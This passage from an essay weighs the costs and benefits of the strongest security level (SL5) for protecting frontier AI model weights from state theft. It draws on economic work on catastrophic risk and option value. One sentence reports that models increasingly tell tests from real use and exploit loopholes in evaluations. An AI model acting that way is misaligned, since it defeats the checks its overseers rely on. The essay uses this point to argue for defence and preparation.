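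| x | Defence per unit deployed | Remaining probability of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 4 | 1 | 50% |
| 25 | 4 | 20% |
| 100 | 9 | 10% |

Quadrupling the stakes therefore only halves the acceptable risk. The defence costs at most 25% of the loss the firm would expect without it. This is the same limit as in Gordon and Loeb's first family with β = 1, because Choi uses essentially the same curve. Both assume that the first dollar reduces risk the most, so the rule offers no independent support for modest spending on a defence like SL5, where spending comes in large blocks.

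Choi's more original finding is that better AI can lead a firm to use less of it if breaches are severe. For example, suppose breach severity is 2 and the firm's organisational readiness, which adds to the value of each unit, is also 2. As capability rises from 0.5 to 2, the best deployment falls from 1.5 units to 1, then rises to 3 by a capability of 8. Deployment falls in the middle range because the extra cost of security and breaches grows faster than the extra productivity. Choi expects this decline only where firms give more capable systems wider access to data and more authority to act. A firm can avoid it by limiting each system to the access and authority its task requires.

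Choi studies firms that use AI, and the theft of a developer's weights is a different kind of breach. But Choi's model suggests an option beyond choosing between SL3, SL4 and SL5. A developer that could not justify SL5 for all its research could run its most capable model at fewer sites, or for fewer projects, and protect those more strongly. This would help only if the smaller operation were harder to steal from, since a thief needs just one copy of the weights.

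### Putting a price on catastrophe

The $5,000 billion loss from runaway compounding affects the result of the money example more than any other number. One way to check it is to ask what people would pay to avoid a small risk of death. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the value of about $10 million that US government agencies put on a life when they design safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of American economic output per head.

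For about 340 million Americans, that comes to $34 trillion. The $5 trillion loss in the example is therefore equivalent to a 0.15% chance that everyone in the United States dies. If the probability of runaway compounding stays at 5%, SL5 would be worth its cost once the loss reached $13.9 trillion, equivalent to a 0.4% chance. If a thief's runaway compounding carried a 1% chance of killing everyone in the country, the break-even probability of runaway compounding would fall from 13.9% to about 2%. SL5 is easy to justify for readers who think such a theft has even a slight chance of leading to catastrophe, but probably not for those who expect mainly commercial and military harm.

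Simple multiplication exaggerates what people could pay, because each further dollar hurts more as they become poorer. Jones allows for this in a model of how much a society should spend on reducing AI's existential risk. In his central case, the risk is 1% over ten years, spending can remove at most half of it, and spending a full year of national output would remove a quarter of it. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of output every year for the decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. That result counts only people alive today, and giving weight to one future generation of the same size raises the best spending level to 29.5% of output.

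Jones had no good evidence for most of these inputs, so he ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn from wide ranges. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of output, but it was zero in a third of the runs, mostly those where the risk was low and spending was ineffective. In his central case, making spending five times less effective would reduce the best amount to zero, even with the risk still at 1% and lives still valued at $10 million.

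The case for SL5 also depends on how much it reduces theft. Suppose it lowered the yearly probability of theft by one percentage point instead of eight. Even if runaway compounding were 5% likely and would cause a loss of $34 trillion, SL5 would prevent about $18 billion a year in expected losses, far less than $60 billion.

In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones put the right level of spending on AI risk at 1% or more of American output, or over $310 billion a year. The invented cost of SL5 is about a fifth of that. But the $310 billion would have to cover all work to reduce existential risk from AI, and Jones does not say how to divide it. Research on making models safe might reduce risk more per dollar than better security against theft.

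His approach also needs two adjustments before it fits a theft. First, the owner's model may itself bring some risk of catastrophe, so the calculation should count only the risk the thief adds. Second, it should count the lives lost when security delays research, as well as those lost in a catastrophe. Jones found in earlier work that people should accept fairly large risks from AI if it would also help them live longer, which implies that slowing AI research can lead to deaths. Suppose each month of delay led to 2,000 deaths that new treatments would have prevented. At $10 million a life, the three months a year lost to SL5 would add $60 billion to its cost, doubling it. With the $34 trillion loss, the break-even probability of runaway compounding would rise from about 2% to a little over 4%.

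## Should a small chance of runaway compounding decide the matter?

In the money example, only 5% of thefts lead to runaway compounding, but that outcome accounts for 82% of the average loss. A developer could dismiss it as speculative and plan for a fading boost, a forecast that would be right three times out of four. SL3 would then look cheaper than SL4, at $6 billion a year against $8.4 billion. But when all three outcomes are counted, the developer would lose an average of $48.9 billion a year by staying at SL3.

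People routinely insure against unlikely outcomes. Quiggin (2018) notes in *Why extremely unlikely climate events matter* that the UN's climate panel calls an outcome "extremely unlikely" if its probability is between 0 and 5%. By that definition, most of the risks people guard against, including car crashes and dying in any given year, are extremely unlikely.

So the small chance has to count, but it is less clear whether it should also settle the choice between SL4 and SL5. Climate economists have argued about a similar problem for years.

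### How a tail can take over

The tail of a probability distribution covers extreme outcomes. As outcomes become more extreme, their probability falls exponentially or faster in a thin tail, and more slowly in a fat tail. *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (Pindyck, 2010) compares two distributions for global warming by the end of the century that give nearly the same probability for warming of 4.5°C.

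| Warming of at least | Probability with a thin tail | Probability with a fat tail |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5°C | 10.5% | 10.3% |
| 10°C | 0.67% | 4.1% |
| 20°C | 0.0045% | 1.7% |

Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that fat tails are hard to avoid when people have to learn from limited data. Even if outcomes follow a normal distribution, which has thin tails, estimating its spread from a finite number of observations produces a forecast that looks almost normal in the middle but has fat tails. More observations help, but no finite number removes the problem, because extreme events are rarely observed.

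Weitzman combined this with a standard assumption that an extra unit of consumption is worth more to people the poorer they are. The usual formula for its value is C^(−η), where C is consumption and η measures aversion to risk. If η is 2, losing 90% of consumption makes the next unit worth 100 times as much, and losing 99% makes it worth 10,000 times as much. This value grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. Because Weitzman's model has a fat tail, the value rises faster than the probability of such losses falls, so the expected benefit of guarding against disaster is infinite. He called this result the dismal theorem.

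Taken literally, the theorem implies that society should give up nearly everything it produces to reduce the risk. Weitzman didn't take it literally, and put a floor under consumption based on the value V that people place on survival, measured in multiples of their consumption. With η at 2, a society in his model would pay a share pV / (1 + pV) of its consumption to remove a probability p of the end of life. If p is 0.5% and V is 1,000, that share is 83%. If V is 100, roughly the value that studies put on one person's life, it is 33%. The floor removes the infinity, but the answer then depends heavily on V, and nobody knows what V should be for a whole civilisation.

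### Nordhaus and Pindyck reply

Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, distinguishes two ways a tail can matter, using the example of building near an earthquake fault. Planners might allow for the worst earthquake in 100 years, then in 1,000, then in 10,000. If the safe distance from the fault grows but eventually settles, the tail affects the policy without preventing a sensible choice. Nordhaus calls this weak tail dominance. Under strong tail dominance, which the dismal theorem requires, the distance never settles and there is no best policy.

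Nordhaus thinks strong dominance needs unusual assumptions. In a simplified version of the theorem, a fat tail is not enough, because η must also be greater than 1 + k, where k is smaller for fatter tails. He estimated k at about 3 from falls in output per head across 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, and concluded that η would have to be at least 4, more than economists normally observe. His evidence is less reassuring than that suggests. For the very worst declines, his estimates of k were about 2.3, which would require η of only 3.3, within the range of 1.5 to 4 that Pindyck reports economists use. The record also contains no collapse of civilisation, so it is little help in estimating the part of the tail that worried Weitzman.

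Nordhaus's other objections are stronger. If zero consumption is infinitely bad, society should pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however small the chance of a hit. Societies don't behave like that, and it is hard to see why they should. He also points out that the theorem doesn't include policy. If nothing can prevent the worst asteroid strikes, they shouldn't affect what anyone does, however much they add to the expected loss.

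Pindyck focuses on the welfare formula. An extra unit of consumption might be worth an enormous amount to a starving society, but not an infinite amount. If its worth has a maximum, the expected benefit is finite even with a fat tail. The thin-tailed distribution in his comparison can then justify more spending than the fat-tailed one, because it assigns more probability to moderately bad outcomes. In his main case, this happens whenever the extra unit reaches its maximum worth before warming reaches nearly 10°C.

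Pindyck thinks insurance can be worthwhile even without a fat tail, provided a catastrophe has a significant probability and the policy greatly reduces the harm. But the money to avoid every catastrophe comes from the same budget. If there were twelve catastrophes and society would pay 10% of its output to avoid each one alone, paying that much for all twelve would take 120% of output.

Economists still disagree about the theorem. Anthoff and Tol (2021) tested it in three climate models and found support in only one, at low discount rates (when people give the distant future nearly as much weight as the present). They also analyzed published estimates and could not reject the theorem.

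### What carries over to stolen weights

A theft could do immense harm, but the harm would be finite, so the infinity doesn't apply here. The money example already gives that harm a value. The example is a case of weak tail dominance, where an unlikely outcome strongly affects the answer but an answer still exists.

Weitzman's point about limited data does apply here, especially to the returns to research, r. If the standard error of Epoch AI's chess estimate were the only uncertainty, there would be about a 0.3% chance that r is high enough for runaway compounding. The earlier table gave about 30% for the same central figure because it also allowed for AI research differing from improving a chess program. Nearly all of that 30% therefore comes from a judgement about how similar the two fields are, and more chess data would not narrow that uncertainty.

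The pessimistic estimate, centred on 0.4, is just as sensitive to the width of its range. Widening the range from a factor of three either way to a factor of five would raise the chance of runaway compounding from zero to about 15%, and nobody has good evidence for either width.

A ceiling on software efficiency would not rule out extreme harm. Weitzman considered a similar objection about climate change, that physics might set a maximum temperature, and answered that the damage at very high temperatures would still be almost unknown. Similarly, if a thief's software stopped improving after a millionfold gain, we still wouldn't know how much harm the thief could do with it.

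Nordhaus's point about policy weakens the case for SL5. Weight security can prevent only harm that would not happen anyway. A state that failed to steal the model might still reach runaway compounding a little later, on its own or by stealing from another company. If that would happen half the time, preventing the theft would avoid an average of $2,500 billion of harm rather than $5,000 billion. The break-even probability for SL5 would then rise from 13.9% to 28%, above the 2.5 to 25% range estimated for a state thief.

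### Is this Pascal's mugging?

Critics often compare such arguments to a story called Pascal's mugging. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises an enormous reward in return. *Pascal's mugging* recounts a version in which the reward is 1,000 quadrillion happy days of life. If Pascal thinks there is a one in ten quadrillion chance that the mugger is telling the truth, the promise is worth 100 happy days on average, so he hands over the wallet. If he had thought the chance was smaller, the mugger could have promised more.

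The story is absurd, but the reasoning behind it is hard to fix. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine someone with exactly one year left to live. The devil offers to swap that year for a 99.9% chance of ten years, then for a slightly lower chance of a hundred years, and so on. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 trades the person has less than one chance in 10^21 of living any longer, although each trade looked good.

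Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of how to value such gambles has at least one of three unattractive features:

- A *reckless* theory recommends giving up any certain good for a tiny chance of a sufficiently large one.
- A *timid* theory sometimes rejects an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk.
- A *non-transitive* theory allows A to be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

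Maximising expected value is reckless if value has no upper limit. Monton's *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019) proposes avoiding this by treating very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake, an approach philosophers call Nicolausian discounting.

Ignoring small probabilities requires a threshold, and any threshold causes trouble. Pruss (2022), in *How to discount small probabilities*, describes a game that pays a random whole number of dollars, from −1 up to some very large number. Every result is extremely improbable, but the game is obviously worth playing. According to *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, any procedure for deciding which improbable outcomes to ignore leads either to verdicts as extreme as those it was meant to avoid or to circular preferences. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Pascal's mugging* adds that a risk of 1 in 100 per century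 is also a risk of 1 in 5.2 billion per minute, so a threshold between the two would count the danger when it is measured per century and ignore it when it is measured per minute.

A chance of several per cent is not tiny in the sense that this dispute concerns. Pruss takes it for granted that the threshold would be below 1 in 100. The chance that matters to a developer is admittedly lower than 5%, because a theft has to happen first. At SL4 in the money example, the chance of a theft followed by runaway compounding is 12% × 5% = 0.6% a year, or about 1 in 170. SL5 would lower it to 0.2%. A developer that stayed at SL4 for five years would face about a 3% chance, roughly three times an American's lifetime chance of dying in a car crash. (Expressed per day, the same risk is 1 in 61,000, which a threshold of 1 in 10,000 would wrongly dismiss.)

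Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* argues more carefully that some small probabilities can be ignored because evidence is often too coarse to determine them. Evidence about r is coarse, but it doesn't suggest a probability too close to zero to measure. The plausible values for a state thief differ by a factor of ten, and rounding them all down to zero would discard most of what researchers have found.

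The size of the loss also separates this case from a mugging. If the chance of runaway compounding is 5%, SL5 pays for itself if the theft would cause a loss of $13.9 trillion, which is less than half a year's American output. If the chance were one in a million, the loss would have to be about $700 quadrillion, thousands of times what the world produces in a year. Someone could reach such a figure by counting trillions of future lives, but that argument would give them a reason to buy SL5 at almost any probability. It would resemble a mugging, and a developer should be suspicious of any case for SL5 that works only with losses on that scale.

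### Choosing the smallest regret

If the probabilities are this uncertain, a developer might prefer a rule that doesn't use them, such as *minimax regret*. For each possible outcome, the developer calculates how much worse each option would be than the best option for that outcome. It then chooses the option whose largest shortfall is smallest.

If compounding runs away in the money example, SL4 costs $6 billion and leaves a 12% chance of losing $5,000 billion, for a total of $606 billion. SL5 costs $66 billion and leaves a 4% chance of the same loss, for a total of $266 billion. The regret from choosing SL4 is therefore $340 billion. The table gives every regret, in billions of dollars a year, alongside the expected total cost.

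| Level | Regret if the boost fades | Regret if it is sustained | Regret if it runs away | Largest regret | Expected total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL3 | 0 | 30 | 1,234 | 1,234 | 91.5 |
| SL4 | 2.4 | 0 | 340 | 340 | 42.6 |
| SL5 | 60.8 | 44 | 0 | 60.8 | 78.2 |

Minimax regret favours SL5, while expected cost favours SL4. They differ because minimax regret ignores how likely each outcome of a theft is, although it still uses the chance of theft at each level. It compares SL4's largest regret, $340 billion, with SL5's, $60.8 billion, even though the first arises after 5% of thefts and the second after 75%. Weighting every regret by its probability gives an average of $18.8 billion for SL4 and $54.4 billion for SL5, so SL4 is again favoured, as it is under expected cost.

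Minimax regret ignores probabilities, which is hard to defend when there is some evidence about them. In this example, it would favour SL5 whenever the loss from runaway compounding exceeded about $1,510 billion, even if the chance of that loss were one in a billion, which is very close to the mistake in Pascal's wager.

A milder version of the rule considers only probabilities within the estimated range for a state thief. At a 25% chance of runaway compounding, SL4 costs a developer an average of $44 billion a year more than SL5, while at 2.5%, SL5 costs an average of $46 billion a year more than SL4. These regrets are almost equal, so SL5 came out clearly ahead in the table because the original rule weighted runaway compounding as if it were certain to follow a theft.

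### Looking for a choice that holds up

In robust decision making, a method that RAND researchers helped develop, an analyst tests each option under many combinations of assumptions rather than starting from one best estimate. The analyst finds the conditions in which each option does badly, then tries to design an option that avoids those failures.

We can do a small version of this with the money example. Suppose the chance of runaway compounding is 2.5%, 10% or 25%, the loss from it is $1 trillion, $5 trillion or $34 trillion, and SL5 costs an extra $20 billion, $60 billion or $100 billion a year. This gives 27 combinations, with everything else unchanged. SL4 has the lowest expected cost in 14 of them, SL5 in 13, and SL3 in none. The table shows how often SL5 is best for each value.

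| Input | Low value | Middle value | High value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of runaway compounding | 2 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| Loss from runaway compounding | 1 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 8 of 9 |
| Extra yearly cost of SL5 | 6 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 3 of 9 |

These counts are not probabilities, because there is no reason to assume the 27 combinations are equally likely. An analyst who included more cases with huge losses would find more support for SL5. The exercise is more useful for showing that the case for moving beyond SL3 doesn't depend on any of the three inputs, and that the case for SL5 depends most on the size of the loss.

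Wrongly choosing SL4 can also cost far more than wrongly choosing SL5. SL4 costs up to $664 billion a year more than SL5, when the chance and the loss are both high and SL5 is cheap. SL5 costs at most $94 billion a year more than SL4. That suggests looking for a cheaper way to get most of SL5's protection. Suppose a developer kept its most capable model at one SL5 site and ran the rest of its research under SL4, for an extra $20 billion a year. If this protected that model as well as full SL5 would, it would beat SL4 in six of the nine combinations of chance and loss. In the other three, it would cost at most $14 billion a year more than SL4.

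### Catastrophes that protection could cause

Strong security, like theft, carries a small chance of catastrophe, but the argument so far has considered only the risk from theft. Weitzman raised a similar issue about climate change when he asked how its fat tail should be compared with the fat tails of its remedies, such as nuclear power and geoengineering.

A careful developer that slows down may lose its lead to a careless one. If the new leader tests its models less thoroughly, it may be the first to automate AI research and to lose control of the result. It may also protect its weights badly, in which case the thief steals from the new leader instead.

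Isolation can also hide problems in the owner's model, because it keeps most outside evaluators away. A dangerous flaw that the company's staff have missed, or have reasons to play down, is then more likely to remain until the model has a large role in designing its successor. That could lead to a catastrophe even if nobody steals the model.

The third danger is that successful protection concentrates power. If no rival can steal the most capable model and no open model comes close, its owner could gain an unchecked economic or military advantage. The owner might be a company, or a government that took control while helping to protect the weights. Compartments would make misuse harder to notice, because fewer employees would know what the model was doing. Giving outside auditors access and dividing authority over the model would address this danger more directly than leaving the weights exposed.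 Exposure would be a poor remedy because the thief best able to use the weights is probably another state.

Nobody seems to have estimated how likely runaway compounding is, but we can calculate how likely it would have to be to change the decision. If 5% of thefts lead to runaway compounding, SL5 lowers the yearly chance of that catastrophe by 0.4 percentage points. The next table assumes that a catastrophe caused by too much protection would be equally bad.

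| Loss from either catastrophe | Added yearly risk that would make SL5 not worth buying |
|---|---|
| $5 trillion | None needed, since SL5 already costs too much |
| $34 trillion | 0.24 percentage points |
| $340 trillion | 0.38 percentage points |

The figure in the last column never exceeds 0.4 points, however large the loss becomes. Once the stakes are high enough, the money hardly matters, and the developer has to compare two small probabilities. Enormous stakes are then no reason to choose SL5, because they are present on both sides of that comparison.

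SL5 could easily add 0.4 points of risk. Suppose it made a careless rival 20 percentage points more likely to take the lead, and a careless leader raised the annual chance of catastrophe by 2 points. The added risk would be 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 points, cancelling the whole reduction. These inputs are invented, but they are no less plausible than the figures in favour of SL5. A developer with a long lead might face a much smaller risk of being overtaken. Weitzman argued that vague probabilities of disaster deserve more attention, and the probabilities of losing the lead and of a resulting catastrophe are even vaguer than those for theft.

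The result of minimax regret depends on which disasters are listed, so counting these dangers changes it too. A fourth outcome might be one in which a theft would bring only a fading boost, but security lets a careless rival take the lead. If SL5 made a $5,000 billion catastrophe 10 percentage points more likely and SL4 made it 1 point more likely, the regret from choosing SL5 would be about $561 billion. SL4's largest regret would still be $340 billion, so the rule would favour SL4.

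SL4 does much better on the same test. Compared with SL3, it lowers the yearly chance of theft by 18 points, and so lowers the chance of a theft followed by runaway compounding by 0.9 points. Whether the loss is $5 trillion or $34 trillion, SL4 would stop being worth its cost only if it added more than 0.9 points of catastrophic risk. That seems unlikely, because its main measures, such as the cap on outgoing data, slow researchers much less than full isolation and don't have to keep evaluators out.

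For SL5, the balance depends on which measures a developer adopts and who else adopts them. Shielded rooms and tamper-resistant chips make theft harder without hiding the model from evaluators. Strict compartments also make theft harder, but they do hide the model. A shared standard would remove most of the danger that a careless domestic rival takes the lead. Giving outside evaluators permanent places inside the secure site would preserve some of the checks that isolation removes. With both, a 5% chance of runaway compounding could justify SL5 if the loss were in the tens of trillions of dollars, but without them a developer could spend $60 billion a year and leave the world no safer.

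## When should the strongest measures be bought?

A developer can stay at SL4 this year, pay for the parts of SL5 that take longest to put in place, and decide on the rest once it knows more about what a thief could do. Economists have a theory of when such waiting is worthwhile.

### The value of waiting

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) considers the development of wild land that nobody could later restore. Suppose flooding a valley for a dam would earn $100 million, and the valley left alone is worth either nothing or $180 million, with equal odds. Its average value is $90 million, so a planner who must decide today should flood it. If a year of study would reveal the true value, the planner could flood a worthless valley and keep a valuable one, for an average of $140 million. The $40 million gain over flooding today is the quasi-option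 value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. Waiting is worthwhile if the delay costs less than that.

Dixit and Pindyck made a similar argument about business in a 1994 book on investment. A company that spends money it can't get back gives up the chance to wait and see how the market develops, so it should invest today only if the investment is worth more than its cost. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) examines how the two ideas are related.

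Nobody can recover stolen model weights, so protecting them after a theft is useless. That favours strong protection now, before anyone knows how much is at stake. But a developer also can't recover the money it spends on a shielded building or the months of research it loses to strict rules, which favours waiting.

The case for waiting is stronger when more of the spending is a one-off. In the money example, SL5 costs an extra $60 billion a year, and a developer could stop paying if the danger turned out to be small. It would learn just as much with SL5 in place as without it, so waiting has no special value and the break-even probability stays at 13.9%. But suppose SL5 also requires a one-off $20 billion for buildings with no other use, and the developer will know for certain within a year whether a theft would lead to runaway compounding. If it waits and learns that a theft would not,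 it avoids spending the $20 billion. The break-even probability for buying at once therefore rises to about 18%.

Because a theft can't be undone, waiting to buy SL5 is riskier the longer the developer takes to learn what the weights are worth. Each year at SL4 instead of SL5 adds 8 percentage points to the chance that a thief gets the weights before then. If the chance of runaway compounding is 5%, waiting still costs less on average, but the option to upgrade later is worth little to a developer that can't get SL5 when it wants it.

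### How long each level takes

The lead times differ greatly between levels.

| Work | Time needed | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| SL3 controls | 6 to 12 months | Staff can introduce them in stages |
| SL4 | No published estimate | |
| Secure buildings for SL5 | Years | Shielding and physical barriers belong in the original construction |
| Security features in chips for SL5 | Years | Designers must include them before manufacture |
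| Switching on SL5 after preparation | 3 to 6 months (a goal) | Depends on how much the developer has prepared |

The SL3 figure comes from RAND, which had already warned in its 2024 report that rapid progress in AI would require security investments to start immediately. Nevo wrote in 2025 that if national security suddenly depended on protecting AI from hostile states, the United States would still be years from being able to do it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that keeping ideas from the same attackers might also take years of preparation.

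Money can't always shorten the wait for better chip security. Thiergart and colleagues want an AI chip to protect its own memory even if an attacker controls the computer around it. Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend partly on that computer's main processor for this protection, and commercial designs generally aren't meant to resist physical attacks. A developer that asks for changes after a chip is finished has to wait for a later generation.

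One weakness is that an attacker might combine individually authorised operations in a way that leaks data. A developer might be able to fix this sooner, without waiting for new hardware, by allowing only larger blocks of code that it had checked both separately and in combination. Thiergart and colleagues think this would avoid the need for the chip maker's help but might make the software harder to build.

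### Where the SL5 programme stands

The main effort to shorten the wait is the SL5 Task Force, which Thiergart co-leads. It began work in March 2025, and that May she said it aimed to give American AI laboratories the option of deploying SL5 within three years, or by about May 2028. She thought the infrastructure work needed to happen in one to two years and that the field was already about three years late.

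The task force has since grown from about 40 people to a technical group of 100 and a separate group of executives. Its target is now "2028/2029", which allows a later finish than the original target. It also wants a developer to be able to activate SL5 within six months of deciding to, or within three to six months according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. According to the Foresight Institute's 2026 profile *Lisa Thiergart*, the group is now writing standards, building proofs of concept and advising laboratories.

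Its most visible product is the draft standard of March 2026, and no later version seems to be public. The draft covers only work that developers must plan years ahead. Most of the ordinary controls will come in later revisions, which will build on the US Defense Department's rules for cloud systems that hold secret information. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether any encrypted long-distance link can withstand attacks by the most capable states. They thank security officers at OpenAI and Anthropic for their help but caution that this doesn't imply endorsement. No developer seems to have announced a data centre built to the draft.

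Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) reports that by 2 April the company had begun two longer-term "moonshot" security projects, in case it becomes a target of the world's best-resourced attackers. It set targets for this work in the second half of September 2026.

The Institute for Security and Technology thinks that on the present path SL5 will probably not exist before AI reaches the thresholds for automated research. Thiergart and colleagues cite OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028. If a laboratory had them in January 2028, and SL5 became available at the end of that year and took six months to activate, the laboratory would run its research-automating models without SL5 for about 18 months.

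### Paying for a shorter wait

A developer can pay to prepare for SL5 without paying for SL5 itself. Suppose it would need 24 months to get from SL4 to SL5, and that spending $3 billion now on designs, vetted staff and chip contracts would cut that to six months. These figures are invented, like the ones they build on.

Once the developer knows that a theft would lead to runaway compounding, SL5 removes $400 billion of expected loss a year (8% × $5,000 billion) and costs $60 billion, for a net gain of $340 billion a year. Having SL5 18 months earlier is worth 1.5 × $340 billion = $510 billion. If there is a 5% chance that the developer will learn this, preparation is worth an average of $25.5 billion, more than eight times its price.

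Preparation breaks even at 3 / 510, or about 0.6%, far below the 13.9% needed to justify SL5 itself. The threshold is lower because the developer pays the $3 billion whatever happens, but starts paying $60 billion a year only if the danger turns out to be real. Even the lowest earlier estimate for a state thief, 2.5%, is about four times the break-even figure.

The sum slightly overstates the gain, because a thief who takes the model in the first year does no extra harm by taking it again in the second. Allowing for this lowers the $510 billion to about $450 billion and raises the break-even probability to about 0.7%.

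The price of preparation matters more. Nevo put full-scale SL5 facilities at tens of billions of dollars, so $3 billion would not pay for a finished site. If a six-month wait were possible only with a $30 billion site already built, the break-even probability would be 5.9%, and a developer that accepted the 5% figure should not build it. Preparation also goes out of date as chips and models change, and the developer could afford to renew a $3 billion programme several times, but not a $30 billion one.

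The example also assumes that the signal arrives before the theft. If a thief already has the model, faster protection can help only its successors. If there is a 30% chance that the theft comes first or that no clear signal ever comes, the average value of preparation falls from $25.5 billion to about $17.9 billion, still well above its cost. Preparation would stop being worthwhile only if that chance exceeded 88%.

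However, preparation does not reduce losses incurred before the signal. If recognition comes a year late, the developer spends that year at SL4 when it should have been at SL5. In the runaway case, this costs it $340 billion, whether or not it prepared.

### What would reveal compounding, and how late

The most direct evidence that progress is accelerating would be software efficiency doubling in less and less time while the number of chips stays fixed. The change is small at first. Suppose the first doubling takes three months. With Davidson and Houlden's allowance for experiments and duplicated work, the next three would take 2.9, 2.7 and 2.6 months at r = 1.3, and 3.3, 3.6 and 3.9 months at r = 0.7. If the developer can measure each doubling time only to within 20%, the ranges for the two cases stop overlapping at the fourth doubling, about 11 months after the start if progress is accelerating.

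The next table shows the chance that a thief takes the weights before SL5 is running, with those 11 months added to the wait. It uses the earlier yearly probabilities of theft at SL4, which are 12% in the money example and about 37% if a state makes the theft a top priority.

| Situation | 12% a year | 37% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Prepared, signal at once | 6% | 21% |
| Prepared, signal after 11 months | 17% | 48% |
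| Unprepared, signal at once | 23% | 60% |
| Unprepared, signal after 11 months | 31% | 74% |

Against a top-priority operation, even a prepared developer that waits for clear evidence has roughly an even chance of losing the weights first.

A developer with fully automated research and many chips would get its evidence sooner. If each doubling took 11 days, the earlier estimate for the first, four would take about six weeks. But in the six months needed to activate SL5, the developer could complete another 16 doublings, even if progress didn't accelerate. A useful trigger for such a developer therefore has to come before full automation.

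Some measurements are available earlier but are less reliable. A developer can track the share of its research that AI models do, or how much each gain in capability raises researchers' output. But Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply two possible thresholds for self-sustaining feedback, gains of 7% and 15% per point of capability, and a trigger set at 15% would come too late if the true threshold is 7%.

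Tests of the models themselves can also give late warning. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability could go undetected. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, points out that a company might not test a model at all if it was built for a small internal project and never meant for release. OpenAI's policy partly allows for late evidence by covering models that the company forecasts will reach its highest threshold, as well as those that already have.

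In the money example, the developer should buy SL5 once the probability of runaway compounding reaches 13.9%, which is well short of proof. If it starts at 5%, it needs evidence about three times as likely to appear when a theft would lead to runaway compounding as when it would not. A few doublings in a row, each faster than the last, might provide that evidence well before the measurements ruled out a fading boost.

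A false alarm costs about $55 billion for each year that SL5 is in force, after subtracting the losses from ordinary theft that SL5 prevents, while a correct alarm gains $340 billion. The developer could therefore accept about six false alarms for every correct one. This calculation leaves out the risk that a slower developer loses its lead to a careless rival, which would make false alarms more expensive.

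Bengio and colleagues call the general problem an "evidence dilemma". Governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act too early, or leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data. Preparation makes the dilemma less severe for SL5, because it costs little compared with the measures themselves and doesn't commit anyone to using them.

Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, reach a similar conclusion about slowing AI development. They would set thresholds for automated AI research in advance, and they argue that their preferred response will be impossible without preparation. They also want preparation to be cheap or otherwise useful if the danger never appears. A $3 billion programme meets that test much better than SL5 does, particularly since vetted staff and better chips would also help at SL4.

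### A thief who acts before the threshold

In the table, the yearly probabilities of theft are the same before and after the trigger. An attentive state, however, would probably hurry to steal the model before the trigger. If a developer publishes the capability at which it will move to SL5, the state knows that its chances will fall once a model reaches that point, and it can plan its operation for the months before. An intruder already inside the network has the same incentive to act early.

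The model just below the threshold may also be nearly as useful as the one just above it, because the developer's policy sets the threshold and the model need not change much on reaching it. Suppose the developer reaches its threshold with a new model in June and moves only that model to SL5. A thief who copied the previous model in March could train it further, and a state with plenty of chips might cross the same threshold a few months later.

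This is a reason to set the trigger one model generation early. The developer would begin to activate SL5 when it expected the next model to cross the threshold, and train that model inside the secure site. Otherwise the weights would spend the whole training run at SL4, where a thief could copy an unfinished version nearly as good as the final model. But training inside the site is harder than only running a model there, because the draft standard makes it difficult to use several sites at once.

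When a developer activates the strongest measures, it also has to remove anyone who has already broken in. Tightening the rules on its existing network might leave an undetected intruder with access to the weights. Moving to new equipment in a prepared building would be safer, but the developer would have to buy that equipment beforehand. The developer could also keep the exact threshold for activation private and let an outside auditor confirm that one exists. A state would then know less about when to attempt a theft, but the public would find it harder to hold the developer to its promise.

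### Protecting fewer models, or for less time

Applying SL5 to a whole company is the most expensive option. The draft standard applies its strictest rules only to "covered models", which each developer chooses based on their capabilities. *Closing the AI Security Gap* proposes a similar approach called "differential security", in which companies would give stronger default protection, roughly SL4 or higher, to any internal model that poses more risk than their best public one.

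The earlier $20 billion version has a single SL5 site for the most capable model. If it lowers the probability of theft by the same 8 points, it removes $24.4 billion of expected loss a year at a 5% chance of runaway compounding. The break-even probability of compounding then falls from 13.9% to 3.9%, so this narrower version would be worth buying as soon as it was available, without waiting for a signal.

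The benefit would no longer cover the cost if a thief could get much the same capability from a less protected model in just 18% of cases. A company may keep several versions of one model, including some without safety training and some adapted for particular research tasks. An SL5 site for the main version achieves little if a similar version is stored on an ordinary server. *Closing the AI Security Gap* therefore recommends a full inventory of internal models and an automatic first check to identify which ones need closer evaluation. The check should cover what a model can do, which internal systems it can reach, and what a thief could do with it.

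The $20 billion figure also assumes that few people need to work at the secure site. Under the draft standard, even one covered model needs an isolated network around its enclave. A research-automating model is useful because it takes part in a large share of the company's work. If most researchers need to see its output, the isolated network grows until the developer is paying for something close to full SL5.

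Small pilot sites might be a cheaper way to start. Nevo suggests that the US government build sites that can run models but not do their main training. These would test the technology and serve as "emergency" facilities for models that turn out, after training, to need the strongest protection. Such a site could receive a model quickly, but it couldn't protect the weights during training or undo an earlier theft. It also couldn't train the model's successor, so a developer that used the model for research would still have its next set of weights somewhere less secure.

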